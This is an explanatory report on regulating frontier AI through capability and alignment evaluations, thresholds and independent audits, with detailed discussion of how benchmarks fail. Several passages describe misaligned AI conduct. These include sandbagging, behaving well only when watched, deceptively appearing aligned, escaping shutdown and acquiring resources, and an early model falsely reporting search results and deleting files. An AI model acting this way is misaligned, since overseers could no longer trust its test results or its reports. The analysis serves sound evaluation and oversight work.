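# Capability Evaluations, Alignment Evaluations and Independent Audits as a Basis for AI Regulation

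## The proposal and the terms it uses

One proposal for regulating advanced AI would base a company's legal duties on tests of what its models can do. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Developers of weak models would face few formalities, but one whose model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would have to tighten its security, produce evidence that the model behaves as intended, and let outsiders inspect that evidence.

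The proposal relies on tests because nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. A frontier developer trains a very large network on data and finds out afterwards what it has learned, unlike an aircraft engineer, who puts each function in on purpose. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who compared predicting an untrained model's abilities to "a fun guessing game". The paper adds that developers sometimes do not know what a model can do even after testing it.

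### The chain from test to consequence

The developer first tests a model for dangerous capabilities, during training or before release, and compares the result with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stricter duties begin. Below the threshold, the developer carries on much as before. If the model reaches it, the developer must show that the model does not tend to act against the intentions of its developer or users, and that safeguards stop people from misusing it. An independent auditor then examines the tests and the developer's conclusions. Finally, a regulator imposes consequences, for example by delaying a release or fining a developer that skipped a step.

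Companies have already adopted much of this voluntarily. Sixteen companies signed a set of frontier safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of developers' published safety frameworks: if a model can give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. Amazon's framework bars public deployment of a model that reaches one of its "critical capability thresholds" until the company has suitable mitigations in place. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, pointed out in a call for research proposals that the conditional form appeals to people who otherwise disagree, because someone who doubts that AI will ever become dangerous can accept a duty that begins only when it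 does.

These frameworks cover most of the chain on paper, but a company cannot provide its own regulator. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, sorts the commitments on evaluation into six categories: which capabilities the company will test; when it must test and what result counts as crossing a threshold; how it tests; what part outsiders play; what it will publish; and what it must do in response to a given result.

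To illustrate the process with an invented example, suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, and a model crosses the threshold for hacking if it breaks into a simulated corporate network without human help in at least a quarter of attempts. The company's testers give Heron hacking tools, train it a little further on similar problems and let it try forty times. It succeeds fourteen times, which puts it over the threshold, so the company must guard the files that make up the model more closely against theft and cannot release it yet. The testers then give Heron routine maintenance jobs on a network where an administrator's password lies in an open file, and check whether it uses the password without permission when a job gets hard. Another team poses as criminals and tries to get Heron to produce attack code despite its training to refuse and the filters that screen its answers.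 Both sets of results look good, and the company cites them in a written argument that release is safe. An auditor reads the logs, repeats a sample of the tests, interviews staff, and discovers that the password test used a version of Heron from six weeks before the final one. The regulator forbids the release until the company has repeated that test on the version it plans to release.

### "Can" and "tends to"

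The proposal relies throughout on a distinction between capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it is made to try as hard as it can, as in Heron's forty attempts on the simulated network. It doesn't show whether the model would do the same thing unprompted. An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, and in particular whether it acts against its developer's or user's intentions, as in the test with the unguarded password. A model that passes an alignment evaluation may still be able to break into networks, but the company claims that it won't do so of its own accord.

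A safeguard evaluation tests whether the measures around a model prevent its misuse or limit the harm it can do. Some writers count this as part of alignment, but one reason to separate the two is that a model that does exactly what its user wants would also help a criminal. Heron's good behaviour in the password test is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to the team that posed as criminals.

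Capability evaluations also differ from benchmarks, though the two overlap in practice. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI safety evaluation methods, describes benchmarks as the main way of estimating capabilities so far, but adds that they often fail to establish a true upper bound. Regulators need something close to that upper bound, because a thief who stole Heron would keep trying after the first failed attempt. Elicitation is therefore important. It consists of the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Heron's tools, extra training and forty attempts were all elicitation.

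Two further terms describe ways a test can mislead. Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability on a test, whether deliberately or because of its training. Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises that it is being tested. This matters most for alignment evaluations, because a model that behaves well only when observed would pass them.

Whatever the tests show, the company has to use the results to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind rests on an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, whatever it tends to do. After Heron's fourteen break-ins, the company could not make that argument for hacking and had to argue from the model's conduct and its safeguards instead.

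People use the word "audit" for almost any outside look at a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of a frontier developer more narrowly, as a combination of evaluation and verification carried out against relevant standards and with deep access to non-public information. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Under this definition, an academic who probes a chatbot through its public website is assessing the chatbot but not auditing the company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of legal and policy instruments, similarly distinguishes measuring what a model does from checking whether claims about it are true. The survey does not count, for example, a duty to audit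 once a year if the provision does not specify what the audit examines.

Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given what the auditor could see and had to assume. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. One recent idea for deepening access is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer and can see some or all of what its own staff can.

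### Where the proposal came from

The main ideas took shape within a single year. In a 2023 talk, Beth Barnes, who led the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (the team later became the independent organisation METR), began by asking why anyone would release a catastrophic system. Either its makers would wrongly believe it was safe, or they would know the risk but release it because they expected a rival to do so anyway. A good test can correct the mistaken belief. It also eases the pressure from rivals if it is concrete enough for all of them to agree to the same condition, since each then has less reason to fear that the others will go ahead.

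Barnes's team asked what a model would need to be able to do to cause a given disaster, and turned the answer into a test. It chose to test whether a model, with fine-tuning if necessary, could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The results at the time were very poor. Barnes showed an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, working on a small part of such a task, which was to find where a certain quantity appeared in a file of code. Its search returned nothing, but the model opened the empty results file, declared that it had found matches and wrote a summary of them. On other occasions it deleted every file on the server.

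Barnes drew the simplest form of the inability argument from this. The model did not refuse to attempt dangerous tasks, so the case for its safety rested on its inability to do them, not on its good intentions. She expected later safety cases to depend on alignment as well, which would raise harder questions about whether testers had covered all the circumstances and whether a model was waiting for a chance to misbehave. She granted that the tests were expensive and left room for an auditor's personal judgement. Given what training runs cost, she worried less about the expense than about an auditor favouring or disliking a particular company. She proposed writing good standards first, then persuading willing companies to adopt them, and then asking governments to make them compulsory.

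On 25 May 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced a fuller statement of the case, which its researchers had written with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to build other AI systems, and distinguishes these from a model's propensity to use them harmfully.

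The paper also gave a rule for combining capability and alignment evaluations. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This assumption serves to order the work and does not imply that the model is malicious. Testers first establish the worst case, and only if it is bad enough must the developer produce strong controls against misuse and strong evidence of alignment. The paper proposed that outside researchers have access to models and that independent auditors judge whether a model is safe to deploy. It urged policymakers to mandate such audits for highly capable general-purpose systems. It also called model evaluation necessary but not sufficient, because some risks depend on the world into which a company releases a model, and tests of the model alone will not find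 them.

The literature on dangerous-capability evaluations was then very thin. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt work together when evaluations find danger, could cite only one introductory paper on the subject. Yet in a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 98% already agreed that companies building the most advanced AI should run such evaluations, and 93% agreed that they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

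Later in 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its scaling policy, described how voluntary policies might grow into regulation. In his account, companies first promise to stop building larger models when tests reveal certain capabilities, and to resume only after meeting targets for safety and security. While models remain weak, these policies rely almost entirely on capability evaluations. Companies openly acknowledge in them that nobody yet knows which test could show that a model is safe if it might be capable of taking control from humans. Governments see the policies in operation and turn them into law. By the time models are close to being able to take control, researchers have learned to examine a model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden aims, and governments require this examination before companies scale further. A company that cannot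 pass has to stop scaling and work on understanding its models.

Hubinger put capability tests first because he thought they were far harder to cheat than alignment tests. If testers fine-tune a model on the task they want to measure, the training should overcome most attempts to hide the ability. A deceptive model can easily look aligned, because it only has to behave well while someone is watching. He expected behavioural tests to work for capabilities but eventually fail for alignment.

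One reader objected that demanding concrete tests would lead the field to measure whatever was easy and mistake the numbers for understanding. Hubinger replied that his scheme acknowledged that no alignment test yet existed, and that every account of success so far assumed a solution to some open problem. He offered the scheme as one way things could go well, and did not expect it to happen by default. Legislators have since written parts of it into law.

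### The argument in six premises

*Declare and Justify* argues that effective regulation requires the assumptions behind evaluations to be explicit. The argument for the proposal has six premises when its own assumptions are made explicit.

1. Tests can measure dangerous capabilities. A score has to track the ability to do harm in the world, and not merely skill at tasks that resemble it.
2. A reassuring result deserves trust. When a model fails at a dangerous task, it fails because it lacks the ability, and not because the testers tried too little or the model held back.
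3. Developers or regulators can set thresholds in time. Each threshold must exist before a model crosses it, at a level that leaves room to prepare, and in terms definite enough to show when a model has crossed.
4. A developer can show that a model above a threshold is safe. The evidence must cover both the model's own conduct and the safeguards against people who would misuse it.
5. Outsiders can check all this. Auditors need the skill to judge the evidence, enough access to see it, and enough independence to report what they find.
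6. A failure has consequences. Someone must have the power to stop or penalise a developer that crosses a threshold without the required evidence, and must be willing to use it.

If all six premises hold, a regulator can leave weak models largely alone and hold back dangerous ones until there is evidence that they can be released safely. The case for release depends on different premises as models become more capable. For a model below every threshold, the case is an inability argument, which requires sound measurement, trustworthy negative results and well-placed thresholds, but doesn't require knowing whether the model is aligned. Once a model crosses a threshold, inability no longer rules out the harm that threshold covers, and the case for release depends on what the developer can show about the model's conduct and safeguards.

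## What a capability benchmark measures

The first premise is that tests can measure dangerous capabilities. Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to give a model to a would-be terrorist and observe what they do with it, so testers use safer and cheaper substitutes. The premise holds only as far as those substitutes resemble real misuse.

### From a threat to a score

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The team starts with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, with what resources and by what route. It then identifies which abilities the route requires, and which of those an amateur would struggle to get elsewhere. An amateur with money can buy a centrifuge, for instance, but would normally need practice to work out why a dish of cells keeps dying. To test that ability, the team chooses proxy tasks, such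 as questions about what went wrong in a described experiment, and decides how to mark the answers. It also needs a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks, because a score of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing what a virologist or a student would get. Finally, the team has to judge what the score implies about the threat.

Open Philanthropy preferred tests of a specific dangerous ability to tests of a more general ability that comes before it. By that standard, a test of hacking is better than a test of programming, and a test of the hardest part of hacking is better still. It found that even Cybench, a good hacking benchmark made up of security puzzles, fell short because it did not test whether a model could discover the previously unknown software flaws that the most serious attacks exploit.

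The way a benchmark is marked can distort the choice of what it tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testers who decide to mark by machine drift towards testing abilities that a machine can mark easily. The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, advises testers to check automatic marks against human judgement on a sample of answers.

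The right baseline depends on the threat. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while experts with PhDs scored 69.7%. This comparison doesn't measure what an amateur could do with o3's help, which should be compared with what an amateur could do with a search engine.

A score on an easy test is more useful for what evaluators call ruling a risk out than for ruling it in. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, because many students who pose no threat also pass. Once models pass all the easy tests, developers can no longer use the results as reassurance, but regulators still have no proof of danger. Open Philanthropy sought tests hard enough to rule a risk in.

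### Construct validity

Psychologists met the same difficulty long ago, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call what they want to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about it. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of people claiming that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark has measured only its accuracy at answering maths problems.

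For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences and had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it set, how it scored them and what its makers claimed. They found weaknesses in almost every paper. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

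These figures show that a published benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures. The review covered only academic benchmarks published at conferences, so a developer's private test for bioweapons knowledge may not have the same faults. The percentages are also approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues examined one example in detail: GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that its makers presented as a probe of reasoning. To solve one, a model has to read the problem correctly, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, and a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of the three. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but they had more reservations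 about interpreting its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning".

Statistics can partly test whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions for benchmarks that claim to measure mathematical reasoning. Their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and that shared pattern should be distinguishable from the pattern for other abilities (discriminant validity). *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) frames the issue as whether solving olympiad problems draws on all the components of reasoning, and only on those.

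Discriminant validity is the harder condition to meet for tests of dangerous capabilities. A newer and larger model tends to do better at almost everything, so its score on a hacking test may rise along with its scores in law and chemistry. The rise alone does not show that the test measures hacking specifically. The most convincing check would be to compare scores with what happens outside the test. But nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics to compare with, so testers try to make the test more like the threat.

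### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What happens in it | Main cost | What still separates it from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | A model answers questions and a program marks them | Experts to write the questions | The model takes no action and no user has to follow its advice |
| Agent tasks | A model uses software tools over many steps to finish a job | Building the tasks and timing people on them | Each task has a clear goal and a definite end |
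| Simulated network attack | A model tries to take over a practice network | Building a realistic network and running long attempts | A practice network may lack the defences and oddities of a real one |
| Human uplift trial | People attempt a job with or without a model's help | Staff, premises and months of participants' time | Volunteers do a safe version of the job with the models of the day |

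The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a cyber range, a simulated corporate network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. A question set can test knowledge of each step separately, but an attacker has to complete all of them in order. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each step and cannot retry. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per step, it is about 72%. A small improvement that would barely change a question-set score can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice a model that can recover from its mistakes does better and one that gets stuck does worse. Testing a model on the range measures these effects directly. The range can also score models by the number of steps completed, which shows progress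 long before any model finishes the attack.

Its result still depends on the network. If nobody on the practice network is watching for intruders, a full takeover shows that a model can chain the steps together, but not whether it could do so undetected. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that testing whole systems, or several agents together, introduces more sources of variation than testing a model alone. More realistic tests therefore tend to be less precise as well as more expensive.

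Official guidance so far deals mostly with the cheaper kinds of evaluation. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but are useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. The International Network built its July 2026 guide on that draft and left out uplift trials, tests of safeguards and tests of what a model tends to do. It also refers testers elsewhere for agent tasks, although it says many of its practices apply to those tasks.

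### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

An uplift trial measures whether a model makes people better at a task than they would be with other resources. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest public trial of this kind in dual-use biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, they brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, into a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

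The participants had five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a common laboratory tool and was not dangerous. Nobody taught the participants any technique or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

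Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished in either group that this is only weak evidence that the models were no help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates it saw, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to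 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Because this analysis was chosen after the trial, it deserves less weight than one fixed in advance, though it uses far more of the data than the nine completions alone.

The trial is a direct check on the question sets, because the team had picked the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and leading models were already outperforming experts on several of these. In the laboratory, the same models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and unsuitable reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Part of the gap may also have come from the users. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A more practised amateur might have got more help from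 the same models, although heavier users in the trial did no better at growing cells.

Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then all three companies had released newer models. They caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The estimate of 1.4 applies to the mid-2025 models and cannot be used as an upper limit for their successors. Wrong DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles, and a model that stopped making those errors might help much more. The trial also did not cover the whole threat, since it supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks.

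The internet group's success rate will stay useful for longer. Later trials can use it as a baseline of about 7% for novices working without AI, and to calculate how many participants they need. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would need roughly 300 people in each group. That is about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and more than a regulator could demand for every new model.

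### How much a short test can settle

A test can measure exactly the right ability and still mislead because it is too short. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at 60% of tasks solved, and a model solves 14 out of 20. Its score is 70%, but the twenty tasks are a sample from all the tasks that the tester might have set, and a different twenty would have given a different score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If *p* is the observed proportion and *n* the number of tasks, its two ends are

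[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, it runs from about 48% to about 85%. The threshold of 60% lies well inside, so the result cannot settle whether the model's true success rate is above or below it. If the model had solved 70 tasks out of 100, the interval would run from just over 60% to 78%, barely clear of the threshold.

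Heron, the invented model that broke into a simulated network in 14 of 40 attempts, has the same problem. Its score of 35% is above the 25% threshold, but the interval runs from 22% to 50%. All 40 attempts were also on the same network, so more of them would improve the estimate of how often Heron breaks into that network but provide almost no evidence about how it would do on others.

NIST's draft distinguishes two sources of variation in benchmark results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Repeating the test reduces uncertainty from the first source, but only more tasks, or more varied ones, reduce uncertainty from the second. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22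 models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can separate the two and estimate accuracy on the wider class of questions that a benchmark represents.

The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that an AI agent often succeeds at a task once and then fails at it under identical conditions. They want evaluators to report this inconsistency because a business needs software that works every time. An attacker who can retry without penalty needs only one success. An attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An agent can therefore score too low for business use and still be a serious threat, depending on how many attempts the threat model allows.

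### Measuring ability in hours

Percentages have another drawback, which is that they depend on the mix of tasks. A model can score 90% on an easy set and 10% on a hard one. METR, the evaluation organisation that grew out of Beth Barnes's team, tries to avoid this by measuring how long a task a model can complete, where a task's length is the time that a skilled person needs for it. METR collects tasks ranging from seconds to many hours, estimates the human time for each, and has the model attempt them all. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

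P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + exp[ −β (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) ] )

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in square brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

By the formula, a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. For an 80% chance of success, the task could be no longer than about 24 minutes. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that someone can leave the model alone for two hours and expect the job to be done. The two hours is also the time a human would need for the task, not the time the model takes.

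The method builds the human baseline into its unit of measurement and can place weak and strong models on the same scale. It fails when the tasks are too short to challenge the models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take a person 16 hours or more. If a model tried each of those five once and solved three, the Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 23% to 88%. Solving all five would still be compatible with a true rate of 57%. Beyond 16 hours, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and METR describes such measurements as unreliable. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

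The values also depend on details of the analysis. When METR corrected its modelling in the same month, the values for recent models fell by up to 20%, although the models had not changed. A legal threshold set at a week of human work would currently be beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Most of the tasks involve software, so a long horizon is better evidence that a model can do engineering than that it can help in a laboratory.

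### Faulty and exhausted benchmarks

Benchmark tasks can themselves be flawed, as OpenAI found when it checked two of the most widely used programming benchmarks. SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes real bug reports from open-source software projects. A model sees the report and the code, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests that the project's own programmers wrote. OpenAI found many unfair problems in the original and published a cleaned version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

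The companies reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified for the next year and a half. Then progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI examined the problems that models still failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the hidden tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

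That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the known faulty ones would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time. The fifth of the benchmark that the best model had not solved therefore consisted largely of faulty problems, not harder tests of programming ability.

OpenAI also found an error that raised scores. The bug reports and their fixes were public, and companies train models on public code. When OpenAI had one of its models probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce parts of the original solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix for one problem when given only its identification number. Evaluators call this contamination, and it means that a score partly measures memorization. Nobody can assume that contamination cancels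 out the effect of the bad tests, which lowered scores.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers move to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. By July, the share of its 731 public tasks that the best models could solve had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, and a review by AI agents under human supervision marked 200. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass.

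If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed many of the broken ones, through loose tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives direct evidence of prior knowledge. It reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to judge its products, but here it published findings against one benchmark it had made and another it had endorsed.

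FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, was meant to avoid contamination and stay difficult as models improved. Epoch did not publish most of the problems, and at launch the best models solved fewer than 2%. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version after finding faults in 42% of the problems. On the hardest tier, added in July 2025, the best score at launch was about 5%, but by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that top scores no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

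Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that all the models being compared pass it, researchers can no longer use it to rank them. A regulator may still need the test if passing it was the threshold, because a new developer's model could fail. But the regulator can no longer use it to distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it, and the two may call for quite different precautions.

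### A rule that names a benchmark

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the proposal's first premise. Tests can show that one generation of models is much more capable than the last, and a range or an uplift trial can provide some evidence about a particular threat. These methods are much less able to show which side of a precise line a given model falls on, and a law that specified a benchmark and a pass mark would depend on that. Such a law would also become outdated quickly. A legislature that took OpenAI's advice in February 2026 and named SWE-Bench Pro would have had to amend its law by the summer.

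It seems better for a law to name the ability and the threat, and to leave the choice of test to a body that can change it quickly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does something like this, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility, but does not prescribe a benchmark. Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, is more flexible still. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. However, a company that designs its own test can, knowingly or not, design one that suits it, and regulators then struggle to compare different companies' results.

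Whoever chooses the test also has to fix the version, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the marking method, since changing any of them can move the score. The regulator also has to decide how to treat a model whose uncertainty interval includes the threshold. It could apply the stricter duties only if the whole interval lay above 60%, which would exempt the model that solved 14 tasks out of 20. It could instead apply them unless the whole interval lay below 60%, which would cover that model. The second version suits severe harms better. It also gives a developer that believes its model is safe a reason to pay for a longer test, whereas the first gives developers a reason to keep the test short.

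Keeping a benchmark's questions secret protects them from contamination, so NIST has begun a programme that tests models on unpublished data inside a closed environment. But OpenAI's engineers found the faults in the programming benchmarks by reading the questions and tests, so a secret benchmark needs an independent reviewer who is allowed to read its questions and tests.

Because the different kinds of test vary in cost, it makes sense to use them in sequence. A regulator could require cheap question sets for every frontier model, follow high scores with agent tasks or a cyber range, and reserve uplift trials for the few cases where a great deal depends on the answer. A benchmark that overstated an ability would then do less damage, because it would usually lead to some unnecessary testing rather than a blocked release. But if a benchmark understated the ability, no further test would follow,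 so the early tests would have to err towards flagging models for more testing.

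## Why a low score does not prove that a capability is absent

The proposal's second premise is that a reassuring result can be trusted. A success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure can come from weak testing or from the model holding back, rather than from a lack of ability. Anyone who argues that a model lacks an ability has to rule out both of these explanations.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

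*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability (a lower bound), but not that it can do no better (an upper bound). In its main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2. A Google team then gave the same model a different scaffold, which is the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

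More attempts with the old scaffold would not have revealed this, because GPT-4 Turbo's 5% was already a fair measurement of the model in that scaffold. Suppose Heron, the invented model, had failed all forty attempts on the simulated network. The standard calculation would put its success rate at no more than about 7%, with 95% confidence. But that limit would apply only to the tools, prompts and budget the testers used.

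According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have brought out everything a model can do. A model can also learn from the material in its context, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might still learn what it lacks while attempting the task.

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about evaluating misuse than about evaluating models that act on their own. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better at bringing out dangerous abilities than the people who might misuse the model. They can have advantages over an amateur criminal, such as a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or permission to fine-tune it. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model's files or the company publishes them, so a negative result is reliable only while the company keeps the files private. Barnett and Thiergart doubt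 that current evaluations bring out dangerous abilities even as well as misusers could. A misaligned model acting on its own is harder still to assess, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

A model can also do so well on a test that its testers cannot find the upper limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

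### How much elicitation can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put elicitation techniques on a common scale by estimating how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with a technique as a model trained with compute *C′* does without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

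Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. On tests of facts and maths, one model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat a model trained with 20 times as much compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On many benchmarks, asking a model to reason step by step helped as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The techniques also often helped with only one kind of task. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so these figures do not apply to current systems.

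*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers gave models released between April 2025 and April 2026 far more computing at test time than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. They measured computing in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The table gives average gains in percentage points for the six models they tested outside cybersecurity.

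| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
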